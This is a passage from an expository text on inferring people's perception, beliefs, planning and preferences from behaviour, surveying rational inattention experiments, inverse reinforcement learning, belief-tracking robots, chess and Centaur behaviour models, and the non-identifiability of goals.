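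*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) presents the same test as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Krishnamurthy notes that the attention condition holds trivially in a single environment, so an analyst has to watch the person in at least two. He also warns that the test is uninformative if the analyst knows neither what the person values nor how much effort attention takes her. Someone who is indifferent between all outcomes and can pay attention without effort would pass whatever she chose.

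Caplin and Dean tried the test on students, who looked at screens of 100 red and blue balls with no time limit. In the first experiment, either 49 or 51 of the balls were red, with equal probability, and the students had to choose the option that paid a prize for the actual number. As the prize rose from $2 to $30, the share of correct choices rose from 62% to 77%.

That rise alone does not show that they looked harder, because a Boltzmann-rational person with unchanged perception also makes fewer mistakes when more money is at stake. The second experiment helps to rule this out. Students first chose between option A, which always paid 23, and option B, which paid 21 if there were 49 red balls and 25 if there were 51. Counting could gain them little, and when there were 51 red balls only 23% chose B. Caplin and Dean then added option C, which paid 40 if there were 49 red balls and nothing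 if there were 51. The share choosing B when there were 51 rose to 39%. With unchanged perception, a third option should only have drawn people away from B. C probably gave students a reason to count, and those who concluded that there were 51 red balls then chose B.

In a third experiment, the screen had 29, 31, 69 or 71 red balls, and the prize for telling 29 from 31 could differ from the prize for telling 69 from 71. Students chose correctly 73% of the time on the pair with the higher prize and 65% of the time on the other. In the three experiments, 83%, 65% and 79% of individuals, respectively, showed no statistically significant violation of the attention condition. This test is fairly lenient because each person faced each problem only 50 times.

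The data are less informative about the cost of attention. If the averages from the first experiment described one person, the extra attention that raised her accuracy from 62% to 77% would have cost her at least $0.30, because she did not give it when the prize was $2, and at most $4.50, because she did when the prize was $30.

These experiments suggest that an assistant should not assume a person always notices the same amount. If it bases its estimate on the woman's lazy Sundays, it may underestimate how much she notices when she has a train to catch.

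### Why choices can understate what someone saw

The statistician David Blackwell gave a precise sense to the claim that one channel is more informative than another. Channel O₁ is at least as informative as channel O₂ if adding noise to O₁ can produce O₂:

O₂(o₂|s) = Σₒ₁ M(o₂|o₁) O₁(o₁|s)

Here M is a rule for scrambling observations that does not depend on the true state. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when O₁ is at least as valuable as O₂ in every possible decision. For instance, hearing that is 80% accurate is less informative than perfect hearing, because reversing each perfect report with 20% probability reproduces it.

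Many pairs of channels can't be ranked, because each channel is better for some decisions. If the keys might be in the drawer, on the hook or in a bag, a view of the drawer is more useful for some decisions and a view of the hook for others. There may therefore be no single answer to how much someone can see, so an assistant has to work out what they can see that matters for the decision at hand.

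The revealed information structure can never be more informative than the true one, because the true state can affect a person's choice only through what she observed, and her way of choosing may discard some of that. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) describe the choice probabilities as a noisy version of the person's channel in Blackwell's sense. The woman who hears perfectly and slips reveals an 80% accurate channel. The woman with 80% accurate hearing and a prior of 0.9 always says "hook", so her answers reveal no information.

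Information also disappears when several beliefs lead to the same choice. Suppose the woman says "hook" both when she is 60% sure and when she is 90% sure, and does so equally often. Her revealed posterior is then 0.75, a belief she never held. Offering her a bet that pays off on average only if she is more than 80% sure would separate the two cases. Choices therefore set a minimum for how much a person observed, and more varied options can raise it.

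### Evidence from gaze and logs

Records of where a person looked, or what they opened, give evidence about what they can observe without relying on an interpretation of their choices. Carmakers can use such records because a warning about a cyclist helps most when the driver has not seen the cyclist. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) combined a camera facing the driver with one facing the road and identified the object the driver was looking at with 96% accuracy in a laboratory. *TransGaze-Object* (Sharma, Pande and Chakraborty, 2026) tested a different system in real driving. That system was right 60% of the time, compared with 51% for a simpler method that estimates the point of gaze and matches it to an object. The systems and tests differ, so the gap between 96% and 60% is not an exact measure of how much harder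 real roads are, but laboratory accuracy is a poor guide to performance in traffic.

Even perfect eye tracking would show only where the eyes pointed. The review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) stresses that drivers can look at something without becoming aware of it, because their attention is elsewhere. They also take in more through peripheral vision than researchers once thought. An assistant that relies on gaze can therefore overestimate or underestimate what a driver has noticed.

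*Confidence in incomplete visual search* tested how closely noticing a target is related to looking near it. In the experiment, 22 people had 800 milliseconds to find a small, faint target, which was enough time to look at two or three places. When one detected target and one missed target were paired at random, people's gaze had come closer to the detected one about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In a task like this, gaze distance is therefore fairly weak evidence of whether a person noticed something.

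An assistant can account for both tracking errors and lapses in the driver's attention. Suppose drivers notice 90% of the cyclists they look at and 30% of those they don't, and the tracker reports that a driver looked at a cyclist. If such reports are right 60% of the time, the probability that the driver noticed the cyclist is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. If they are right 96% of the time, it is about 0.88. Even perfect tracking could not raise it above 0.90, because drivers miss 10% of the cyclists they look at.

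Logs of messages and files have a similar limit. They can show that a message arrived or that someone opened a document, but not that the person read a particular paragraph or understood it. The absence of a record can be more informative. Caplin describes experiments with Mouselab, software that hides information until a participant uncovers it with the mouse. Many players of a strategic game never uncovered the other players' payoffs, so they could not have been reasoning from those numbers. An assistant can draw the same conclusion about an unopened file only if the person had no other way to learn its contents, such as a colleague's summary. It also has to account for anything it has hidden from the person.

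Asking people what they noticed does not reliably show what they observed either. In inattentional blindness, people who are busy with one task fail to report an unexpected object in plain view. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* found that people who denied noticing such an object still did better than chance when they judged its features. The study suggests that they may have been faintly aware of the object, though unconscious processing could also explain the result. In either case, they took in some information about the object, and an assistant cannot represent this if its only options are that a person saw the object or did not.

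## Working out what a person believes

Even if an assistant knew everything the woman had seen, it could still be wrong about what she believes. She may have watched her flatmate hang the keys on the hook last night and forgotten by morning. She may also misunderstand how something works, such as which way to turn the key to lock the front door.

The Boltzmann rule treats mistakes as random slips and never makes the worse of two options more likely than the better one. It therefore can't explain someone who turns the key the wrong way nine mornings in ten. Her behaviour makes sense if she thinks that turning it anticlockwise locks the door. Telling her the right direction would then help, because it would correct a false belief, but it would do little about random slips. Several research groups have built methods that look for beliefs under which a person's apparent mistakes would have been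 good choices.

### Wrong beliefs about how the world works

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) generalized this approach beyond earlier methods, which had covered only simple kinds of movement or a short list of candidate misconceptions. Its method infers a person's internal dynamics model, the transition probabilities T(s′|s,a) as the person believes them to be. An observer can't learn these by recording what happened after each action, because the person may have expected something else to happen.

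The method assumes that the person sees the true state, has a fixed internal model and makes Boltzmann-rational choices according to it. The observer knows the real dynamics and what the person was trying to do in each training task i. The method then searches for the internal model that makes the recorded actions most probable:

minimize −Σᵢ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ log πᵢ(a|s), where πᵢ(a|s) ∝ exp(Qᵢ(s,a))

subject to Qᵢ(s,a) = Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) [Rᵢ(s,a,s′) + γVᵢ(s′)]

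Here Qᵢ(s,a) is the total value the person expects from taking action a in state s, Rᵢ is the known reward, Vᵢ(s′) is the expected value of continuing from s′, and γ discounts later rewards. The constraint connects actions to beliefs because it requires the values to be those someone would calculate if they thought the world worked according to T. Each task has its own values, but all tasks share the same T.

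Recordings of a single task fit too many possible internal models. If someone only ever steers towards one target, their internal model could be that every action leads straight to it. Recordings with different targets rule this out, since one action cannot lead to all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the internal model to outcomes that some real action could produce. The method then has to infer which action the person thinks they are taking, as when someone presses "left" and expects the effect of "right".

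In simulations, users with badly wrong internal models navigated a grid and a continuous two-dimensional space. The method recovered their internal models accurately, and more training tasks improved the results. In another simulation, the observer successfully used the fitted internal model to infer unknown goals. A standard method failed because it assumed that the user understood the world correctly. Inferring the goals and the internal model together did better than chance, but much worse than first fitting the internal model to tasks with known goals.

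Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, giving nine tasks with known goals. The fitted internal model ran more slowly than the real game, which is consistent with the players' tendency to crash as if they had underestimated gravity. To help the players, a program used this model at each key press to work out where they expected the lander to go next, then chose the action that would come closest to this under the real physics. Players with this help landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

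The fitted model was useful, but the study could not establish that it described what the players believed. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people's true internal dynamics are unknown. They also point out that someone might know the real physics perfectly and still plan with a simpler version because the real one takes too much computation. Slow reactions might produce much the same behavior as mistaken beliefs about the physics. The help also reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which could make the game easier whatever a player believes.

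Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) estimates the rewards and the internal model together, with a prior on how accurate that model is, and tests this on simulated control tasks. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) allows the internal model to change as someone practises operating a robot. It also states that data on a person's true internal model cannot be obtained in practice.

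### Beliefs that change with the evidence

Lunar Lander players can see where the lander is, so their mistaken beliefs are about the rules of the game. The woman's beliefs about her keys can change from minute to minute. *Inverse Rational Control*, by Zhengwei Wu, Paul Schrater and Xaq Pitkow, infers both kinds of belief. It models a person or animal as a POMDP agent that chooses sensibly but may be wrong about how quickly the world changes or how reliable its cues are. Unlike the truck locations in the food-truck experiments, the hidden state here keeps changing, so the agent's beliefs change even when it observes nothing new.

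Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated foraging task. Food appears and disappears at random in two boxes, and the colour on each box gives an unreliable hint about whether it contains any. The agent can wait, walk between the boxes or press a button to open one, and walking and pressing both reduce its reward. In the first box, food appeared with probability 0.15 per step and disappeared with probability 0.05, but the agent assumed 0.2 and 0.1. If it ignored the colours, these assumptions would make it overestimate the chance of food soon after emptying the box (0.34 instead of 0.27 after two steps) and underestimate it after a long wait (0.67 instead of 0.75).

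The observer knows the structure of the task and records the agent's position, its actions and rewards, and the colours it sees. The method estimates the rates the agent assumes, how reliable it thinks the colours are, and its costs. Like the firefly procedure described earlier, it starts from a guess at these quantities, works out what the agent would probably have believed, adjusts the guess to fit the recorded actions better, and repeats.

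The fit never gets worse from one round to the next, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones and may not be the best overall. The result includes a probability for each belief the agent might have held at each moment. To limit the computation, Wu and colleagues divide beliefs into a fixed number of levels. They argue that an animal would struggle to distinguish 70% from 80% confidence anyway.

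After 5,000 time steps, the inferred beliefs correlated strongly with the agent's true ones, and the fitted quantities were close to the true values. The fitted model overestimated how quickly the agent expected food to appear and underestimated how quickly it expected food to disappear. These errors alone would have made the agent open the boxes more often, but the model offset them by also overestimating the cost of pressing the button. Wu and colleagues then simulated a second agent with the fitted values, and it behaved so much like the first that comparing their behaviour would hardly have revealed that their beliefs differed. They expect more data to reduce the errors.

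With real animals and people, behaviour is often the only way to check what has been inferred about them. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues (2020) prepared the method for such cases by extending it to continuous movement and to observations that the researcher cannot see. They trained one neural network to act well under any set of assumptions in the family, so they did not have to solve a new planning problem for each guess about the subject's assumptions.

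*Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) applied the method to monkeys that used a joystick to steer towards a briefly visible target. The fitted model reproduced their behaviour. It suggested that the monkeys valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side, and that they changed how much they relied on their senses when the controls behaved unexpectedly.

Chen, Noel and colleagues (2024), in *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, fitted the model to 14 autistic and 25 neurotypical people on a similar task. The autistic participants took more sharply curved paths, and the model reproduced the behaviour of both groups. The difference between the groups in any single fitted quantity was small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Combining the quantities separated the groups better, and the most important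 one was how much rotation participants expected from a movement of the joystick. The researchers again checked whether the model reproduced behaviour, so they could have missed errors that offset each other, as in the foraging simulation.

Researchers have also applied this kind of inference to simpler movements. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* uses people's attempts to follow a target with a computer mouse to estimate how uncertain their perception is, how strongly they avoid effort and any mistaken assumptions they make about how the target moves. The review *Computational elements of natural vision* describes experiments in which people decide where to look based on their changing beliefs about where something will happen, and presents such behaviour as increasingly suitable for modelling.

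All of these methods depend on choosing the right family of models. Kumar (2019) tries to reduce this dependence in *Belief dynamics extraction* by looking for hidden states that explain an animal's actions and their timing, without first specifying the animal's goals and assumptions. These states corresponded to the agent's beliefs in a simulated forager, and in a monkey some of them matched periods when it seemed to be waiting for food. But a researcher still has to work out what each state means.

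Neural activity could help check beliefs inferred from behaviour. In a talk about inverse rational control, Pitkow described training an artificial neural network to forage, inferring its beliefs from its behaviour, and then identifying those beliefs in its activity.

### Forgetting

The agents in inverse rational control remember everything they have observed. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, instead explain some apparent mistakes by memory loss. An agent with a perfect memory can use each observation to update its belief and then discard it. A forgetful agent cannot be modelled this way, because forgetting an observation also removes its effect on the belief. Zhu and colleagues therefore recalculate the belief at every step from whatever the agent still remembers:

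b̃ₜ(s) = Pr(s | remembered observations and actions at time t)

Their test is a simulated T-shaped maze. The agent has to look at an object in a room at the bottom, such as a ball, and then walk to whichever end of the top corridor has the same object. At each step, it has probability θ of forgetting each remembered sighting of the object. At θ = 0.4, the agent has a 22% chance of still remembering a single sighting after three steps.

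An agent with θ = 0 glances at the object and goes straight to the right end. One with θ = 0.4 stays to look several times, and one with θ = 0.7 sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. An agent with θ = 1 skips the room and guesses, because looking is useless. These agents have learned to act well with the memory they have, so they behave as if they know how forgetful they are. A real person who overrates their memory might not go back to check, and the method could mistake them for someone who remembers well.

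To infer θ, the method uses a nested particle filter, which keeps a set of candidate forgetting rates and, for each rate, a set of simulated memories. After each step, it does the following:

1. It adds what the user has just seen to every simulated memory, and randomly removes sightings at that memory's candidate rate.
2. It calculates the belief that each memory supports, and how probable the user's next action is under that belief.
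3. It gives more weight to the memories that made the action probable, and to the forgetting rates whose memories did so.

The method takes as given how the maze works, what the user is trying to do, what they see at each step and what form their forgetting takes. It estimates the forgetting rate and what the user remembers at each moment. In simulations with 11 possible rates, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the average error in the estimated rate fell by 90% after 45 steps and to about 0.009 after 100. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the method was slow to rule out 0.6 because the two rates can lead to similar actions. The estimates were also less accurate when users chose very randomly. Both of Zhu and colleagues' error measures concern the forgetting rate, so they do not directly show how accurately the method tracked users' beliefs.

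Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could see the whole maze but had to infer the user's memory and beliefs. It could do nothing, take a small penalty to remind the user of what they had seen, or take a larger penalty to tell them what to do. The assistant rarely intervened when θ was 0.3 or below. Between 0.4 and 0.8, it gave many more hints, often reminding users of the object just before they had to choose a direction. At 0.9 and above, it relied more on telling users which way to go, since they would probably forget a reminder immediately.

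The users in this demonstration were simulated and forgot exactly as the assistant's model assumed. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users. For example, the woman might misremember where her keys are, whereas the simulated users only lose information about the object.

### Tracking beliefs around a house

A household robot must also work out where things are and what a person has seen, using only its own sensors. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with a camera and depth sensor. The paper defines a person's belief state as a map of where the person thinks each object is, with one location per object and no probabilities.

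The system keeps one map for the robot and another for the person. Both start from the same map of the house, and the robot must be told when anyone adds or removes an object. When the robot sees the person, it estimates the direction of their gaze from their hips and shoulders. It also estimates a likely route the person took since it last saw them. For each point along the route, it checks which objects on its own map would have been in the person's field of view and not behind a wall, and updates the person's map accordingly. If the robot is wrong about where an object is, its estimate of what the person believes can therefore be wrong too.

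Kolb and colleagues tested the system in a simulated house. A person leaves the house tidy, someone moves most of the objects, and the person then returns and walks through the rooms for about a minute with the robot following. The robot's estimates of where the person thought objects were were off by 0.36 metres on average, much less than the average distance between the person's beliefs and the objects' true locations. Kolb and colleagues attribute more than a third of the error to the simulator, which did not report exactly where the characters were looking.

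Giving the robot perfect information about objects, poses and routes did not reduce the error. Leaving out the estimated routes made almost no difference either, perhaps because the robot was following the person and seldom lost sight of them. A robot that saw the person only occasionally would depend on those estimates much more.

The simulated person noticed every object in view and updated their map by the same rule as the robot, so the error of 0.36 metres doesn't account for real people overlooking or forgetting things. Kolb and colleagues also ran the system on a physical robot, which could maintain a map and infer a person's beliefs despite substantial hardware limitations. They report accuracy only for the simulation.

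In another demonstration, the robot listed the objects whose locations the person had wrong, and a language model chose which ones to mention for an activity such as cooking or doing the laundry. When the language model considered the whole list at once, it found 86% of the relevant objects, but only 56% of its choices were relevant. When it considered each object separately, 77% of its choices were relevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant objects. Kolb and colleagues prefer the second version because they expect people to mind wrong suggestions more than missing ones. *MindHelper* (2026) tests a robot that corrects a false belief only once the belief prevents someone from completing a task.

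### Asking people what they believe

To check an inferred belief directly, an experimenter can look up what a simulated agent believes, but has to ask a real person. Predicting someone's actions more accurately does not show that the inferred belief is correct, because different beliefs can lead to the same actions.

In *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, Kolb and Feigh (2024) had 30 people play a cooking game with a robot partner. Players could see only the part of the kitchen in front of them. The game paused every 30 seconds for two multiple-choice questions, such as where the nearest tomato was or how many more soups the team could make. Kolb and Feigh then compared the players' answers with those of two models. Both models used a map of what the player should have known, but one applied handwritten rules to it and the other used the language model GPT-4.

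The models scored about 50% to 75% for agreement with the players' answers, with half marks for some near misses. GPT-4 did about as well as the handwritten rules or slightly better. Restricting the robot's own view did not significantly reduce the scores.

However, the true state of the kitchen matched the players' answers almost as well as the inferred beliefs did. Keeping track of what each player had seen therefore added very little. Kolb and Feigh think that players quickly saw any changes that mattered for the questions but did not always remember them. They also think that the models did not capture subtleties in human perception and understanding. The answers are also imperfect evidence of what players believed, since a player who is unsure still has to choose one.

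A harder test would need people who hold false beliefs for some time, as the simulated person does after returning to the rearranged house. Kolb and colleagues report that nobody has yet collected people's answers to questions about such beliefs in a realistic home or workplace.

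## Predicting a person's choices, and why choices alone do not reveal beliefs and goals

To predict what the woman will do, an assistant needs to know her policy, the rule by which she turns beliefs and goals into actions, even if it already knows exactly what she believes. She may know that a neighbour keeps a spare key and is at home, but still search the flat for ten minutes because she doesn't put the two facts together.

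### How far ahead a person plans

The Boltzmann rule describes how carefully someone chooses with a single number, β, which takes little data to fit. But *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) points out that the rule makes the probability of an action depend only on how good the action is, not on how hard that is to work out. In the paper's example, a person in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to it. In a second maze, where the best route to the orange star is harder to find but not longer, she goes to the blue star instead. The Boltzmann rule predicts the same behaviour in both mazes, so an observer who relies on it may conclude that her tastes have changed.

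Jacob and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans for a limited number of steps and then favours whichever action looks best. This number, the inference budget k, can differ from one decision to the next:

Pr(a|s) = Σₖ Pr(k|η) · π(a|s,R,k)

Here η describes how often a person or group uses each budget, and R is the reward. The method searches for the η and R that make the recorded actions most probable. It suits planning procedures that give a usable answer whenever they stop, because one run up to the largest budget also yields the predictions for every smaller budget.

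In a first test, simulated agents planned 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. The method predicted 44% of their next actions, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model, and recovered their planning budgets almost perfectly. The Boltzmann model's fitted β hardly differed between the five agents. However, the agents planned exactly as the method assumed.

The gains were small with people. For chess, Jacob and colleagues trained a network on about 6 million moves, then estimated budgets from about 75,000 moves with known ratings and time limits. Their model predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for a model that varied how much players relied on their search rather than how long they searched, and 42.1% for a network that imitated moves without searching. In a game where one player describes a colour and another has to pick it out, their method did about as well as a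 Boltzmann model when they grouped the data by players' skill (84.0% against 83.9%), and slightly worse when they grouped it by difficulty (82.7% against 83.5%).

The budgets are more useful for explaining mistakes. In chess, they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available, as expected if they measure planning. This evidence is indirect, because nobody measured how far ahead the players looked. But an assistant could use the budgets to distinguish a mistake from a preference. Someone who wants the orange star and can't find the route needs a hint at the start, while someone who prefers the blue star needs no help.

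### Learning a policy from examples

A neural network can learn a policy from a large enough collection of choices, without anyone specifying how people plan. An early example was ToMnet, which Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues trained on simulated agents moving around small grid worlds (*Machine Theory of Mind*, 2018). After a few examples of a new agent's behaviour, it predicted what that agent would do next. It also learned that an agent with limited sight would keep heading for an object's old location if the object moved without the agent seeing it, as in a false-belief task. The simulated agents were much simpler than people.

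Chess provides a huge number of records of real choices. Both players see the whole board, so their mistakes come from what they fail to work out rather than from what they can't see. The original Maia model, from 2020, used a separate network for each range of player ratings. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents its latest successor, Maia-3, trained on fast games played on the website Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. Maia-3 predicts the next move from the current position, the seven before it and both players' ratings.

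Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of moves in a test set of 884,049 positions, compared with 52.0% for its predecessor, Maia-2, and 55.9% for the previous best system, Allie. Allie used a network more than four times as large as Maia-3's, along with a search procedure. Giving Maia-3 the earlier positions in a game improved its predictions substantially, although those positions add almost nothing to what a player needs to know to find the best move. Monroe and colleagues suggest that people form plans and reveal weaknesses that make their later moves more predictable. Maia-2 doesn't use earlier positions, which may account for part of the gap between it and Maia-3.

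A score of 57% can be better than it sounds, because a player may choose different moves in the same position. If a player picks one move 60% of the time and another 40%, even a perfect model will match only 60% of the choices in that position. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) therefore compares how often the player and the model produce each change on the board. The Maia-3 test also leaves out the first ten moves of each game and everything after a player first has less than 30 seconds left, so the score does not measure how well the model predicts players who are short of time.

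A rating describes a typical player of a given strength, and predicting one person takes more data. *Matilda* (2026) reports that retraining an earlier Maia on a single player's games improved its accuracy by four to five percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000, the general model often did better. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reduced the requirement by starting from the profiles of players with many recorded games, and gained 1.9 points from 20 games by a new player. At one departure a day, an assistant that needed 5,000 examples of how the woman leaves the flat would have to watch her for almost 14 years. Outside chess, *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports that AI "digital twins" do not yet replicate the views of the individuals they imitate.

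Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, wanted to build a model that could predict people's choices across psychology. They took Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments written out as text, with about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Given the instructions and a participant's choices so far, the resulting model, Centaur, predicts the next choice.

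The table gives the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to what people chose. The specialised models are psychologists' models of particular kinds of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
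| Familiar kind of task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

For new participants, Centaur's score corresponds to giving people's actual choices a probability of about 64% (a geometric average), compared with 57% for the specialised models. The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. In the task with three options, people chose repeatedly between uncertain payoffs. Centaur had trained on versions with two options and with more than three, but not three. The specialised model did hardly better on this task than random guessing, which would score 1.10. The training data contained no logical reasoning tasks. Centaur still did better than Llama on logical reasoning, but it gave people's actual answers a probability of only about 19%.

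### What Centaur's scores leave out

In all of these tests, Centaur saw the person's real previous choices before predicting the next one. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues argue in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) that this can make a poor model look good. Suppose someone chooses the left of two slot machines 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and chooses the right one 50 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices, but a simulated player following that rule would never switch to the right machine.

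Namazova and colleagues therefore had Centaur make its own choices and see their results. In one task, the better option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swapped after 50 trials. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it chose the same option throughout. Llama predicted the recorded choices less well than Centaur did, but adapted more naturally when it made its own choices. The recorded choices in this task came from a simple learning model rather than from people.

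The second task did use human data. People explore more when they have six choices ahead of them than when they have one, and Centaur did not reproduce this difference. Binz and colleagues had reported that, when acting alone, Centaur earned about as much as people on this task (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. They compared total rewards and a fitted measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how the share of best choices changed as the game went on. A model can match people on total rewards and fitted exploration and still make different choices during the game.

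The third task, sorting cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning, was not in Centaur's training data. A specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did and behaved more like people. Centaur too often kept following the old rule after it had changed, or abandoned a rule that was still correct. Success on the magic carpet task therefore does not guarantee success on a different kind of task.

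Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions. They took four tasks on which it had done especially well and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur's predictions got worse but were still better than the specialised models' in all four tasks. Even when Liu and Ding removed everything except the sequence of past answers, Centaur beat the specialised models in two of the four. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers.

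The test with the misleading instruction is weaker evidence for this than the test with only past answers. The participants had never received that instruction, and their recorded answers showed that they were not following it, so a good predictor of their choices should have ignored it. The test with only past answers shows how much of the score a model can get without any information about the task.

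Critics also complain that Centaur remembers more digits and responds faster than people can, according to a news story in Science (2025). Because it works with text, it lacks visual, spatial and motor abilities, which *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) includes among the domains a model of the mind should cover. An assistant watching someone move around a flat would need these abilities. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more favourable, and describes data from recent versions of Centaur as often difficult to distinguish from human behaviour.

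Researchers have since assembled a larger collection, Psych-201, with about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) uses it to compare language models' behaviour with people's, and finds that models behave less like people after post-training, the later stages of training that turn a raw language model into an assistant. Training that makes a model more helpful may therefore also make it worse at predicting what its user will do.

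Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that the whole approach leads to a model of behaviour without cognition. Such a model would be enough for many purposes, such as forecasting how many umbrellas a shop should stock. But an assistant needs to know what its user is trying to do, and even perfect prediction of the user's behaviour doesn't supply that.

### One policy, several minds

Even if an assistant could predict what the woman would do in every possible situation, it still could not deduce what she wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function R, which represents what she values, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains her skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits her if p(R) = π, where π is her actual policy.

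Many pairs fit. If she locks the door whenever she goes out, for example, all of the following do:

| Planner | Reward | What it says about her |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to lock the door and does so |
| Chooses the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to leave it unlocked and always does the opposite |
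| Ignores the reward and follows a fixed rule | 0 for everything | She locks it out of habit and wants nothing |

These explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her for longer can't show which is right. The difference matters a great deal to an assistant that acts for her, because under one explanation it should lock the door if she forgets, and under another it should leave the door open. Any reward function can explain any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner.

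Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof of this trivial. The obvious response is that the second and third explanations are absurdly contrived and that a sensible observer would prefer a simpler one. Most of their paper tests that response. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Any pair that fits can be turned into the policy by applying the planner to the reward, which takes very little extra code. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
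2. Each pair in the table can be built from the policy with a few extra lines of code. All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. A realistic account of a person has to say how strong each of her biases is and when it applies. People's willingness to pay, for example, shifts with irrelevant numbers they have just seen, and this seems to affect chocolate more than wine. The policy does not determine which deviations count as biases, so the realistic account probably needs a longer program.
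4. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen explanation is very short. The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples but do not prove. The shortest program for a person's policy may contain something like her real goals and way of planning. But this would only make the realistic explanation as simple as the others, and the version with both signs reversed would be just as simple.

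### Assumptions that rule out the strange explanations

People make such judgements about each other all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Their result means that an assistant needs such assumptions too, and that it can't learn them from behaviour alone.

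Fairly weak assumptions rule out many explanations of the woman's behavior. If people are at least somewhat better than chance at getting what they want, she is not trying to leave her door unlocked. But she might still want to do exactly what she does, so that if she turns the key the wrong way, it is because she enjoys turning it that way. Ruling this out requires an assumption about rewards, for instance that she cares whether the door is locked and not which way her hand moves.

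Habits are harder to rule out because people do have them. Suppose a woman stops turning her key after the landlord fits a lock that closes by itself. Most observers would conclude that she had been locking the door for a reason. Under the formal argument, she could still be acting from habit, because a habit's fixed rule can prescribe a different action for every situation. To reject that explanation, an observer has to assume that real habits do not adjust so neatly to consequences.

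These assumptions vary from place to place. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 1984 research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. An assistant that learned its assumptions in one place could therefore misjudge people in another.

Another approach is to learn how a person plans from tasks whose goals are known, as the Lunar Lander study did, and then use that knowledge to infer unknown rewards on other tasks. This works only if people accept the goals they are given and plan the same way on the other tasks. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that an earlier attempt to learn people's way of planning separately from their rewards ran into significant practical difficulties.

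An assistant can also ask people what they want, but in the formal argument an answer is one more action to interpret. If the woman says "I want the door locked", an observer who thinks she always defeats her own purposes can take this as further evidence that she wants it open. Asking helps once the observer assumes that people usually know what they want and usually say so. This assumption is reasonable but imperfect, since people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

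### The umbrella problem

The same difficulty arises for beliefs, even if everyone is perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, whose hand could be beaten by only one unlikely holding. Her opponent, Bob, has been playing confidently, and she calls his bet. She might want to win money and believe from the cards that her hand is better, or she might want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe from his confidence that his hand is better. Her call fits both explanations, although they give her opposite goals and opposite beliefs. Someone who examined her decision procedure could tell which explanation was right, but only if they already knew which parts of it represented the cards and which represented Bob's behaviour.

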